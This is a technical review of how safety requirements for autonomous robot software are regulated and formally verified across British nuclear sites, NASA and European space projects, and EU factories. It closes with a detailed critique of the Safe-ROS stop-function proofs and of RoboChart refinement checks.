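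The two-part justification may change for AI systems. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for ONR, suggests considering a more detailed structure of claims, arguments and evidence in its place, together with assurance based on particular properties. This suggestion is not ONR policy, but the change would probably suit formal verification better, because a proof concerns one stated property, whereas "excellence" is a judgement about a whole process.

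### Rehearsing the argument in a sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets operators and regulators discuss a proposed technology before anyone applies to use it. ONR and the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste disposal in England, first tried this for AI in 2023, with one case on structural integrity and the other on robots in confined spaces. ONR later repeated several lessons, including the need to monitor a system for drift, because its behaviour can change as parts such as motors age. A verified stop program needs the same monitoring, since worn brakes lengthen the stopping distance even though the code is unchanged.

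A second project ran from September 2025 to March 2026 and covered two uses of supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. In both, the program analyses images, performs a single task and stops learning before it goes into service. The participants wrote fragments of mock assurance cases around three claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them at the start, and it will keep meeting them. Formal verification mainly helps with the second claim, and only if the requirements are already sufficiently defined.

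The first use was inspecting welds for Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station. One AI component would sort radiographs (X-ray-like images) into those with defects and those without, and another would decide which defects need action. A human radiographer would review every image with an actionable defect, but only a sample of those the AI had cleared. Nobody would check the AI's decision on most of the cleared welds, so the system is more autonomous than it may appear.

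The target was the industry's current standard, which is to detect 90% of actionable defects at 95% confidence. This is far easier to test than a claim of one accident in 1,000 years. Finding 29 defects out of 29 meets the target, because a system with a detection rate of exactly 90% would do this less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). ONR notes that high-quality manufacturing produces few suitable defects, so even 29 may be hard to collect. The developers had also trained and tested the models only on images with defects, so the tests could not show how often the system would raise a false alarm about a sound weld.

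The second use was handling nuclear waste at Sellafield and at sites run by Nuclear Restoration Services. In one application, the AI would use video of falling drops of sludge to estimate from their shape how runny the sludge is, then advise an operator how far to fill a storage container. The preliminary target was to characterise at least two out of every three drops correctly. The developers had not yet created the training data.

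In another application, AI would pick out particular items from mixed waste, which people now do by eye. The manual process sends no items to the wrong place. The developers want to match that record at higher speed, but their AI currently detects only about 80% of the items. A separate gamma detector, which uses no AI, would check the radioactivity of the items the AI picked out. On this description, the detector would catch harmless items picked out by mistake but not radioactive items the AI missed, so something else would have to find those.

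ONR identified no fundamental reason why either approach would be incompatible with existing regulation. This result is limited because the discussions relied on incomplete information about unfinished designs. ONR states that the report "does not represent a formal regulatory position", and a separate team would assess any real application. The report's technical findings are more useful to someone planning a robot. AI can fail in less predictable ways than traditional software, and incomplete requirements make it hard to say what counts as a failure. Moving a system to a new use means assessing its assurance case again, though lessons from the first use may speed this up. Operators should decide in advance which changes require a full repeat of the checks, because repeating them all after every small update would be impractical.

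### A route map for more autonomy

Adelard's route map proposes an order in which the industry could take up AI. It ranks the relative risk of a system by how much the system does for itself. A system that only gives people information or advice ranks low, one with limited control over equipment ranks medium, and a fully autonomous one ranks high. A second ranking combines the effect of a failure with the chance of noticing it:

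| Failures of the AI | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

The two rankings can differ. If the patrol robot used AI to choose its own route, it would rank high for autonomy. But it would rank low in the table if the lidar and stop program reliably detected its mistakes and a collision would do little harm. Another AI program that examined the robot's photographs and advised staff which drums were corroding would rank low for autonomy. But a report that wrongly described a rusty drum as sound would look just like a correct one, so the program would rank medium in the table if such an error affected safety even slightly. Adelard accepts that advisory systems can be dangerous when they mislead people about critical operations. The table leaves out how often failures occur,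 because that is hard to determine for AI.

Adelard recommends developing assurance methods for systems with at most limited control before tackling full autonomy. The first systems would be ones that cannot interfere with safety functions, such as programs that predict when a part needs maintenance. The next would be systems whose mistakes conventional monitors and hard limits can contain, especially in closed and predictable surroundings. A waste store with fixed drums and a locked door is close to such a setting. Later stages include autonomous systems that are hard to monitor but can always fall back to a safe state. The final stage is safety-critical AI that works under tight restrictions.

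Formal verification would be most useful in the second of these stages. Even when the planner is a neural network, the stop program is ordinary software, so engineers can prove things about it that they could not prove about the network. But Adelard says more research is needed on how much risk monitors and limits can remove. It also places the British nuclear industry early in the first of three phases. In the second phase, which might take one to five years, AI would first be accepted in applications that need only modest reliability. Critical systems would have to wait for the third, at three to ten years.

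ONR's earlier report, *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), examined whether existing regulation was suitable for AI. It judged that the assessment principles were strong but that the guidance beneath them needed interpretation. Five years later, the difficulty is mainly technical. In its summary of the newer research, ONR reports that researchers have not yet found suitable ways to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have significant consequences. It also reports signs that careful system architecture may make this possible for some applications, and says that AI combined with other technology could already be used widely.

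### The United States and Canada

The United States has traditionally relied more on prescriptive rules than Britain has, while Canada has used a mixture of rules and goals. ONR argues that goal-setting regulation copes better with new technology, because rules and detailed guidance take time to mature. This is plausible, but ONR is judging its own system and does not compare the outcomes of any one application under both approaches. Prescriptive rules also help operators, who can find out in advance what will satisfy the regulator.

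Despite these differences, the three countries' nuclear regulators agreed on joint principles in 2024, under the title *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators advise developers to start from existing engineering principles, and discuss human and organisational factors, system architecture, management over the system's life and how to document the assurance case. They use a diagram with four boxes to sort applications by how autonomous the AI is and how serious its failure would be. ONR used the same diagram to describe the aim of its second sandbox, which was to move gradually from the box with low autonomy and the least serious failures towards the centre. The principles are high-level and do not specify how many hours a developer should test or what to prove.

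### What is in use

Robots are already common in nuclear clean-up, but people still make most of the decisions. In a trial at Sellafield reported in February 2026, a four-legged robot followed an operator's hand movements to take swabs for contamination checks. The safety case for a remotely operated robot like this can rely on the operator's judgement in a way that a case for an autonomous robot could not.

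In April 2026, ONR found "only limited examples of deployment" of AI of any kind in operational nuclear applications, particularly where it supports safety-related functions. Environmental permits do not seem to be the main obstacle. A review that the Environment Agency commissioned in 2024 found a growing number of digital and robotic innovations and no significant conflict with permit conditions, although some of the agency's principles might need minor changes for clarity.

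ONR suggests that operators could learn from trials and early operation, provided the system can fail safely. They would begin with strict controls and relax them as evidence accumulated. The patrol robot might spend its first months among empty drums, with a person watching every patrol and ready to stop it. Each patrol would add to the count of failure-free hours. However, any intervention would have to count as a possible failure, because the robot might otherwise have hit something.

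## What do space agencies and factory safety rules ask for?

Unlike a British nuclear licensee, NASA does not have to satisfy an outside regulator about how a Mars rover drives, so it relies on checks by its own staff and a record of who accepted which risk. In a European factory, product law holds the manufacturer responsible for the robot's design, and the employer has separate duties to the people who work beside the robot.

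### Six classes of space software

NASA (2022) sets out its software rules in directive NPR 7150.2D, which expires in March 2027. The directive defines six classes of software, and a project must give each system the highest class that applies.

| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Space systems that carry or support people | Driving software of a rover for astronauts |
| B | Uncrewed space systems, where the software is needed for the main mission | Driving software of a Mars rover |
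| C | Mission support, secondary instruments and the payloads on which NASA accepts most risk | A simulator for testing the Mars rover |
| D | Research and engineering tools | A ground tool that supports mission planning |
| E | Explorations of a design concept | An early prototype of a route planner |
| F | Business and office computing | The payroll |

The software's class determines which requirements apply by default. The developer of Class A software needs a level 3 rating under CMMI, a scheme for appraising how well an organisation manages development. Level 2 is enough for most Class B software. Like ONR's "production excellence", a CMMI rating is evidence about the developer's methods.

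Autonomous robots often begin as research projects, and NASA lets engineers build cheap Class E prototypes. Once a programme adopts a prototype for flight, the prototype's software moves up to the class that fits its new use. A team that kept no requirements or test records would then have to do a lot of work to reconstruct them.

### Extra rules for safety-critical software

NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) treats software as safety-critical if, for instance, it contributes to a hazard, controls one, or detects a dangerous state and corrects it. Its definition of "safety-critical" includes major damage and mission failure as well as severe injury, so a Mars rover's stop program could qualify even though no one is there to be injured.

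Such software must start in a known safe state and reject commands that would be hazardous in the order received. It must react to an abnormal condition in time to prevent harm. No single software event may trigger an identified hazard, and an operator must take at least two independent actions to override a software function. Several of these rules would translate easily into temporal logic. The reaction deadline, for example, has the same form as the rule that the patrol robot must stop within half a second.

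NASA also requires tests of safety-critical code to reach 100% *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. Suppose a rover halts if it is moving on too steep a slope, or if controllers have ordered a halt. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

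| Test | Slope too steep | Moving | Halt ordered | Rover halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the slope, tests 1 and 3 only in the movement, and tests 3 and 4 only in the order from the controllers. If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" between the first two conditions, the code would fail tests 2 and 3. But full coverage would not rule out a deadlock like the Remote Agent's, because MC/DC covers the outcome of each decision but not the sequence in which separate tasks run.

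A further rule limits the cyclomatic complexity of each safety-critical component to 15, unless the project obtains a waiver. For a simple routine, this number is one more than the number of yes-or-no branches. A routine at the limit can still be hard to test fully, since 14 branches in a row allow 16,384 paths. The limit should also help formal verification, because routines with few branches are easier to prove correct.

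### A second team

NASA also requires its larger projects to undergo independent verification and validation (IV&V) by an organisation with its own management, budget and technical staff. The requirement covers the top category of projects, second-category projects with high-priority payloads, and any others a mission directorate selects. NASA describes the top category as highly visible, complex missions with the most at stake.

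The IV&V team starts work long before there is code to run. Under the assurance standard, it checks that the requirements control the known hazards, then follows them through the design and code to the tests. It must independently test every software requirement that traces to a hazard. It must also examine the source code with analysis tools, "including but not limited to static, dynamic, composition, and formal analysis tools".

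That clause is the closest NASA comes to requiring formal verification, but it does not name any property that the team has to prove. The note beneath it lists several acceptable kinds of result without mentioning proofs. A team could plausibly comply by running a tool that searches for common programming errors.

Access to source code is less of an obstacle at NASA than it can be in the nuclear industry, where a supplier may refuse to show its code to a licensee. NASA's project managers must obtain the code electronically in a form that engineers can modify, and must give the IV&V team the code and data it needs. IV&V may continue after launch, and NASA gives the example of a Mars lander that launches while programmers are still writing the software for its work on the surface. The IV&V team must also check the project's acceptance tests for any data, rules or code uploaded later. This matters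 for an autonomous rover because a new rule can change its decisions without any change to the program that applies the rule.

### Who accepts the risk

A NASA project can ask for relief from a requirement, a process called tailoring. It records the request in a *requirements mapping matrix*, a table of all the requirements, along with its reasons and a risk assessment. Technical authorities must approve the request, and the responsible manager must formally accept the risk. Only the agency's chief of safety and mission assurance can make the final decision to change or drop independent verification and validation (IV&V). If the tailoring affects human safety, the people who would be in danger, or their official representative, must formally agree to take the risk.

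This leaves a clear record of who agreed to what, but everyone who signs may work for the agency that wants the mission to go ahead. NASA introduced technical authorities after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, so that engineers could object without answering to the programme's managers. Technical authorities are more independent than a colleague on the project but less independent than ONR, which does not run missions.

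### Where NASA asks for an assurance case

The matrix records compliance with a list of rules, whereas an assurance case is an argument that a particular system is acceptable. Seasly and Benardini (2022) acknowledge in *Adopting an Objectives-Driven Assurance Case Approach* that NASA has traditionally preferred rules. They propose assurance cases for planetary protection, which aims to stop spacecraft from carrying microbes between Earth and other worlds.

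NASA is also moving towards assurance cases more broadly. *Implementing an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Approach to Safety and Mission Success* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard that NASA was then developing for its space flight programmes, and NASA (2025) later published guidance on the same framework. Everett, Dezfuli and Youngblood give several reasons for the change, including the purchase of commercial transport services and the need for clearer accountability when someone accepts a risk. An agency that buys a ride on a company's spacecraft has less control over how the company writes its software, so it makes sense to ask the company to argue that the result is safe. For now, the software directive does not require a rover project to draw GSN diagrams.

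On crewed missions, Class A software has to meet additional test and integration requirements, and the whole spacecraft needs human-rating, NASA's process for deciding that a system is safe enough for people. NASA (2023) collected the technical requirements for human-rating in a separate standard. For crewed missions beyond Earth orbit, the revision history of NASA's *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (2024) shows that programmes no longer have to submit a fixed certification package and may define a Human Rating Plan instead. A plan written for one programme leaves more room for an argument about an autonomous system that the older rules were not written for.

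### European space standards

European space projects generally use standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a body that includes the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry. The standards become binding when a customer writes them into a contract. ECSS-Q-ST-80, the software product assurance standard, last revised in April 2025, requires the supplier to provide an assurance plan and regular reports. It ranks software from A to D by the consequences of its failure.

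These letters mean something different from NASA's. Category A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, for example by killing someone, while software whose failure could lose an uncrewed mission is usually Category B. The supplier may be able to lower the category if something else would prevent the harm, such as a hardware switch that cuts power to the wheels. Like the steel rail in the nuclear store, such a switch can reduce the work needed on the software.

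Software in Categories A and B needs independent verification and validation. The companion software engineering standard, ECSS-E-ST-40, requires 100% MC/DC only for Category A and leaves the level for other categories to negotiation. An uncrewed rover's stop program might therefore need full MC/DC at NASA, if the project classed it as safety-critical, but not in Europe.

ECSS-Q-ST-80 lists formal proof as one of several measures a supplier can choose for critical software, alongside defensive programming and full code inspection. ECSS also published a handbook on machine learning, ECSS-E-HB-40-02, in November 2024. It gives engineers guidance on developing, verifying and validating learned functions, but as a handbook it contains no binding requirements.

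### When a proof can replace a test

Civil aviation lets formal proof replace some tests. Aircraft manufacturers follow DO-178C to get their software approved, and Luckcuck and Farrell single out its supplement, DO-333, as a standard written specifically for formal methods. They write that discussions with regulators in other sectors are only just beginning.

Under DO-333, a manufacturer may use formal analysis to meet objectives that would otherwise require reviews or tests. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the method must never report that a property holds when it might not. The manufacturer must also justify every assumption. If engineers prove a property of the source code and want credit for the compiled program, they must show that the compiler preserved the property.

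Testers measure code coverage with MC/DC partly to find code that doesn't correspond to any requirement. A manufacturer who replaces those tests with proofs has to show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing unintended. The manufacturer still always has to run some tests on the real computer to check that the program and the hardware work together. Airbus has verified some of the A380's software with proofs instead of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately.

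NASA's directive lists DO-178C among its references but not DO-333, and it has no equivalent provision for replacing tests with proofs. A project that wanted to prove its stop program correct and skip the MC/DC tests would need the technical authorities to waive the requirement. The IV&V team would still have to test every requirement linked to a hazard. In practice, a NASA project that uses a proof still has to do most of the testing.

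There are good reasons to be cautious about substituting one kind of verification evidence for another in robotics. *Verification for space robotics*, by Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, summarises a survey of research from 2007 to 2018 in which 32 entries used model checking and only three used theorem proving. The survey also found that proving that the real code matches the checked model was still a weak point. Cardoso and colleagues therefore recommend using several methods on each part of a robot. For their example rover's camera software, they list only testing.

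### Who answers for a factory robot

A nuclear robot may be one of a kind, but a manufacturer can sell the same robot arm to thousands of factories. In the European Union, a manufacturer assesses a machine's risks, compiles technical documentation and signs a declaration of conformity before attaching the CE mark, and for many machines no outside body examines the design first.

A robot arm on its own has no gripper and no task, so nobody can judge whether it is safe in use. The law treats it as partly completed machinery. The integrator, a company that builds the arm into a working installation, takes on the manufacturer's duties for the whole installation. The employer must then assess the risks on site, train the staff and keep the safeguards working.

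The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, follows this division. Part 1 is for the robot's manufacturer and Part 2 is for the integrator. The 2025 editions of both parts, which replaced those of 2011, give more detailed requirements for safety functions and include earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. The standard is voluntary, but a machine built to a standard that the EU has officially listed is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. ISO 10218 does not apply to robots in space.

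### How far apart a robot and a person must be

One way to let people work near a robot is to make it stop before anyone can reach it. The integrator calculates a protective separation distance, S, and installs sensors that trigger a stop whenever a person comes closer than that:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + A

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_h | Speed of the person towards the robot | 1.6 m/s |
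| v_r | Speed of the robot towards the person | 1.0 m/s |
| T_r | Time for the system to detect the person and order a stop | 0.1 s |
| T_s | Time for the robot to come to rest after the order | 0.3 s |
| B | Distance the robot travels while stopping | 0.15 m |
| A | Allowances for sensor error and for reaching past the sensor's edge | 0.2 m |

The person keeps walking until the robot is at rest, which takes 0.4 seconds, and covers 0.64 m. The robot moves 0.10 m at full speed before it begins to brake and another 0.15 m while braking. With the allowances, the total is:

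0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 m

Slower software requires more space between the person and the robot. If the reaction time doubles to 0.2 seconds, both travel for an extra 0.1 seconds and the required separation distance grows to 1.35 m. Slowing the robot to 0.5 m/s reduces the distance. With the same braking force and the original reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the robot would stop in 0.15 seconds over about 0.04 m, and the separation distance would fall to about 0.69 m.

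Formal verification can support only part of this calculation. Engineers could prove that the stop program always sends the stop command within a fixed time after a sensor reading arrives, which accounts for some of T_r. They have to measure the stopping time and distance on the real robot, with its heaviest load. The walking speed is a convention, and someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 m before the robot came to rest and could collide with it while it was still moving, even if every part of the system worked as specified. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a runtime monitor that checks such a distance in a simulated warehouse.

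### Formal methods at each integrity level

The stop function also has to be reliable. The standard IEC 61508 defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), and Part 3 recommends software techniques for each. The recommendations below come from the 2010 edition, and the failure rates are for functions that operate continuously or often.

| | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
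| Formal methods for writing the safety requirements | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal proof for verifying the software | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Tests with 100% MC/DC | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |

A developer may leave out a "highly recommended" technique, but should explain why and agree the reasons with the assessor. The standard also accepts semi-formal methods, such as state diagrams, as an alternative for writing the requirements, even at SIL 4.

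The steps in the table reflect the limits of testing, since demonstrating even the SIL 2 rate would take millions of failure-free hours. The standard recommends more demanding techniques instead, but it does not show that a given set of techniques produces a given failure rate. Following every recommendation for SIL 3 is good evidence that a developer took care, but much weaker evidence that the software will fail less than once in 10 million hours.

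Many safety functions of industrial robots must reach performance level d, a grade in the machine-safety standard ISO 13849 that covers the same range of failure rates as SIL 2. Formal proof is recommended for these functions but easy to leave out, which may help explain why robot makers seldom offer it.

### Safety components that keep learning

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces a 2006 directive and is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It explicitly covers machines whose behaviour can change after they leave the factory. If a component performs a safety function and has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, the manufacturer can no longer approve it alone and must involve a notified body, an independent organisation appointed by a member state, in the assessment. The same requirement applies to a machine with such a system built in, but only for that system.

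A self-evolving machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space. It must record data on its safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. As with the stop program, engineers could formally verify the limit on movement if a small conventional program enforced it.

It is less clear which components count as self-evolving. A network that keeps adjusting itself while in use plainly does, but manufacturers could dispute whether one that they trained in advance and then froze does too. They can avoid the dispute by leaving machine learning out of the safety functions. If the patrol robot used a learned route planner and a conventional stop program, and only the stop program performed a safety function, the rule on self-evolving components would not apply. The regulation thus favours the same separation as ONR's principles, although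 it does not require a proof of the conventional part.

### The three sectors compared

| | Nuclear sites in Great Britain | Space missions | Factories in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The licensee, with ONR's permission where ONR requires it | At NASA, the responsible manager, with the agreement of the technical authorities | The manufacturer or integrator, with a notified body for self-evolving safety components; the employer decides on use at the site |
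| On what document | Safety case | At NASA, the requirements mapping matrix and test and IV&V results, plus human-rating evidence for crews; in ECSS projects, the software assurance plan and reports | Technical documentation and declaration of conformity, then the employer's risk assessment |
| Status of formal proof | Admissible | Admissible; NASA lists formal analysis tools for IV&V, and ECSS suggests proof as an option for critical software | Not required by law; IEC 61508 recommends it at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommends it at SIL 4 |

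## How is a safety requirement proved of a robot's software?

A proof about a robot's software usually begins with a requirement written in English, taken from a hazard analysis. Engineers turn the requirement into a formula, choose the program it applies to, and describe that program in a form a verification tool can process. Benjumea and colleagues took one requirement through these steps for an inspection robot, using an architecture they call Safe-ROS. Their paper includes enough code to show what each result covers.

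### Unverified navigation and a small safety system

The robot is a Scout Mini, a commercial four-wheeled vehicle made by AgileX. It drives between inspection points using standard ROS packages. One package compares lidar scans with a stored map to estimate the robot's position, and another, move_base, plans a path and issues velocity commands. Both work with estimates that can be wrong, so they sometimes steer the robot too close to an obstacle.

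Safe-ROS leaves this navigation software unverified and adds a safety system beside it. The safety system contains one safety instrumented function, a function separate from normal control that detects a hazard and brings the system to a safe state. Here it has to stop the robot when an obstacle is within 5 cm. A third program, the orchestrator, forwards velocity commands unchanged from the navigation software to the motors until the safety system sends a stop signal, and then it sends zero velocity instead.

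This division makes a proof feasible because the safety function and the core of the orchestrator each fit on less than a page. Verifying move_base would mean reasoning about thousands of possible paths and noisy position estimates.

### From an English sentence to a formula

The original requirement is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The team entered it in FRET, NASA's tool for writing requirements in restricted English and translating them into temporal logic. A FRET requirement has fields in a fixed order. The engineer must name a component and a response, and FRET fills in defaults for most of the other fields.

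| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Default | The requirement applies at all times |
| Condition | whenever too_close | Each time an obstacle is too close |
| Component | agilex_agent | The program that has to meet the requirement |
| Timing | Default | The response comes eventually |
| Response | satisfy stopped | The robot has stopped |

FRET translated this into G (too_close → F stopped). G and F are other symbols for □ and ◇, so this is the same formula as the patrol robot's first stopping rule. It has the same weakness, because it replaces "immediately" with "eventually".

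FRET can express deadlines, but AJPF, the model checker the team used next, cannot represent explicit times. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge the resulting approximation and suggest a remedy from earlier work on vehicle convoys, where researchers extracted the decision-making code and checked its timing separately.

The missing deadline matters a lot at this distance. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers 5 cm in 0.1 seconds, and a lidar that scans ten times a second could take that long to report the obstacle.

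In *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), researchers derived 28 requirements for an inspection rover from a hazard analysis and formalised them in FRET. The rover looks for unusually hot places on a grid map and recharges when its battery runs low. The researchers modelled it in Event-B, Simulink and Lustre, and checked the requirements with the tools Rodin and Kind2.

### An agent with one plan

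The team wrote the safety function as a BDI agent, a decision-making program written in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief in such a program is only an entry in a list of stored facts. The agent's language, Gwendolen, comes with a model checker, which was the main reason for choosing it. The agent has a single plan:

```
+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;
```

The plan starts when the belief too_close is added to the list. The condition in braces is always true, so it never blocks the plan. The agent then carries out the action stop_moving and adds the belief stopped.

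A Java program connects the agent to ROS. It finds the smallest distance in each lidar scan and adds too_close if that distance is below 5 cm. When the agent carries out stop_moving, the Java program sends the orchestrator a message containing the value "true".

The agent adds the belief "stopped" immediately after ordering the stop, without checking the wheels. If the motors failed to respond, the agent would hold the same belief while the robot kept driving.

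The belief too_close also needs care, because the Java program in the printed excerpt compares the lidar reading directly with 5 cm. A lidar measures distance from itself, and on most vehicles some bodywork extends beyond it. Unless the lidar is at the edge of the robot or another step corrects the reading, the bodywork could touch an obstacle before the reading falls below 5 cm.

### Model checking the agent

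AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) runs the agent program itself rather than a separate model of it. It uses a modified Java virtual machine that returns to each point where the run could have gone differently and tries the alternatives. The team gave it this property, in which B means "the agent believes":

□ (B too_close → ◇ B stopped)

AJPF could not explore every possible lidar scan, so the team replaced the connection to ROS with a *verification environment*, a program that supplies beliefs at random. AJPF tried every outcome of each random choice and verified that the property held.

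This establishes only that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. The property doesn't mention the action stop_moving. If a programmer deleted that action but kept the rest of the plan, the agent would still add the belief stopped and the property would still hold, but the robot would never receive an order to stop. AJPF can express properties about actions, so a better property would have been that whenever the agent believes too_close, it eventually carries out stop_moving.

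The printed verification environment also leaves it unclear whether the proof tests the plan. At each step it randomly supplies either the belief stopped or nothing, never too_close. If no other code supplied too_close, the "if" part of the property would never be true, and the property would hold even for an agent with no plan. The listing is an excerpt, so the full program may supply too_close elsewhere. To check, the team could use AJPF to try to prove that the agent never believes too_close. A successful proof would mean that the original result is no evidence that the plan works, while a counterexample would show that the search had reached the situation the plan is for.

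The model checker had little to find in a single plan, and Benjumea and colleagues accept that a hardware cut-off could do the present job. The method would be more useful for functions they want to build later, such as guiding the robot back to a door. The plans for such a function could interfere with one another, and a tester might not think of every combination.

### Proving that the stop signal overrides navigation

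The agent's order has no effect unless the orchestrator obeys it. The orchestrator is a Python program, and the team rewrote its central logic by hand in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The Dafny version stores one yes-or-no value, stop_requested, which starts as "no". An incoming message from the safety system sets the value, and an incoming velocity command produces an output. The contract for that output has two parts, in which ¬ means "not":

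stop_requested ⇒ output = (0, 0, 0)

¬ stop_requested ⇒ output = the command received

Dafny turns the program and its contracts into logical statements and passes them to an automatic prover called Z3. If Z3 shows that no input would break a contract, the contract is proved for every possible command. Here the code is a single "if" with one branch for each part of the contract, so the proof is easy. Dafny verified all three routines in the model automatically.

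The team says it proved that zero velocity replaces both current and new commands, but the Dafny model supports only the part about new commands. When a stop message arrives, the model changes the stored value but sends nothing to the motors. It sends zero velocity only when the next navigation command comes in. If move_base issued ten commands a second, the wait could last up to 0.1 seconds, in which a robot moving at 0.5 m/s would again travel the whole 5 cm. If move_base crashed, no further command would arrive, and whether the robot stopped would depend on what its motor controller does when commands cease.

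The model also simplifies each command to three whole numbers, whereas a ROS velocity command has six decimal numbers, three for straight-line movement and three for turning. A Python program that set only the first three to zero would leave the robot free to rotate, and the Dafny proof would not reveal the mistake.

The paper's text and its Dafny model also differ on when the robot may move again. According to the text, normal driving resumes once no new stop signals arrive, but in the model only a message containing "false" clears the stop. The part of the Java program printed in the paper sends only "true".

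The difference matters if the safety system crashes while the robot is beside a drum. With no signal from the safety system, the rule in the prose would let the robot move, while the rule in the model would keep it where it was. Staying there protects the drum, but someone may have to fetch the robot. The published Python code determines which rule the real robot follows. The proof does not establish which one that is, because nobody has proved that the Python program and the Dafny model behave alike.

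### What the tests added

The team then tested the complete system in Gazebo, a 3D robot simulator, using a model of a nuclear waste store. The robot's mission was to visit three inspection points and return to the start. The safety function stopped the robot so often that the team adjusted move_base to keep its paths away from unsafe areas, but the function still intervened several times. These interventions are evidence that the navigation software needs supervision, but frequent stops are also a problem because each one is a demand on the safety system.

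In a laboratory, the physical robot drove among cones and barrels. The team moved some obstacles from their mapped positions before a run and others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. The paper does not report the number of trials or the stopping distances. Even 30 successful stops would support only the claim, at 95% confidence, that the robot fails to stop in fewer than one case in ten.

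The simulated waste store and the real laboratory were different places, so the team could not compare a simulated run directly with a physical one. The University of Manchester's *Simulating the A&V Robot Lab for use in Corroborative Verification* (2026) proposes a project, small enough for a student, to simulate the laboratory itself and have the same robot perform the same task there.

The table follows a stop from the obstacle to the wheels and lists the evidence for each step.

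| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The lidar detects the obstacle | Tests |
| ROS delivers the scan to the Java program | Tests |
| The Java program adds the belief too_close | Tests |
| The agent adds the belief stopped | Model checking of the agent program |
| The agent orders the stop and ROS delivers the message | Tests |
| The orchestrator replaces new commands with zero velocity | Proof about a handwritten model; tests of the Python program |
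| The robot comes to rest before it touches the obstacle | Tests, without published distances |

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps. They state that the model checking does not account for perception errors, message delays or faulty motors, and that the result applies mainly to the safety function's internal decisions. They also point out that a stopped robot is not necessarily safe, for instance if it stops next to a hazard.

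Their prototype falls short of the separation the architecture is meant to provide. The navigation software and the safety system share a lidar, a computer and some ROS packages, so a broken lidar could give both wrong data. They use different programming languages, however, which reduces the chance of a shared coding error. The operating system has no safety certification, and a British licensee or regulator would have to accept AJPF and Dafny before anyone relied on their results. The team presents the work as a proof of concept, and it is a good one. It shows that engineers can trace a requirement from a hazard analysis to running code, but not that the robot stops within 5 cm.

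### RoboChart and refinement

An engineer can also state a requirement by describing all acceptable behaviour, then check that the design never does anything else. In RoboChart, a diagram notation for robot software, the engineer draws the controller as a set of states, such as "patrolling" and "halted", with arrows for the events that lead from one to another. A tool translates the diagram into CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a mathematical language for sequences of events, and the model checker FDR compares the translation with a specification of the acceptable behaviour.

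*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies RoboChart to a nuclear inspection robot that visits four waypoints and measures radiation at each. A safety controller switches the robot between three modes. In Patrol, the robot drives normally. If the dose rate exceeds a threshold R₁, the controller selects Caution and the robot slows down. Above a higher threshold, R₂, the controller selects Emergency Retrieval, and the robot halts and waits for someone to recover it. A low battery ends the mission in any mode.

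A simplified version shows how the check works. Suppose the specification allows any sequence of events in which no "move" follows "dose above R₂". A sequence of events is called a trace, and the design refines the specification if every trace of the design is also a trace of the specification:

traces(design) ⊆ traces(specification)

Now suppose a programmer adds a "resume" button for operators and forgets to disable it in Emergency Retrieval. FDR would return this counterexample:

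⟨move, dose above R₂, resume, move⟩

The specification contains no such trace, so the check fails. Abeywickrama and colleagues avoid this error in their scenario by having the controller ignore operators' commands in both Caution and Emergency Retrieval.

Refinement can also check the deadline that was missing from Safe-ROS. RoboChart uses a version of CSP with an event, *tock*, that marks each unit of time. If the unit is 10 milliseconds, a specification can allow at most five tocks between "too close" and "stop ordered". A design that can let a sixth tock pass before the stop is ordered will fail the check. The result still depends on the real computer keeping to the model's timing.

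A robot that never does anything would pass the simplest check, because its only trace is the empty one. Engineers therefore also check which events the design may refuse, which rules out a patrol robot that never patrols.

A successful check also does not show that the specified behaviour is wise. In Emergency Retrieval, the robot halts where the radiation is highest, and the operator cannot drive it out. This protects against a bad command, but whoever fetches the robot may receive a larger dose. That choice should be made in the hazard analysis, because a refinement check does not assess the specification itself.

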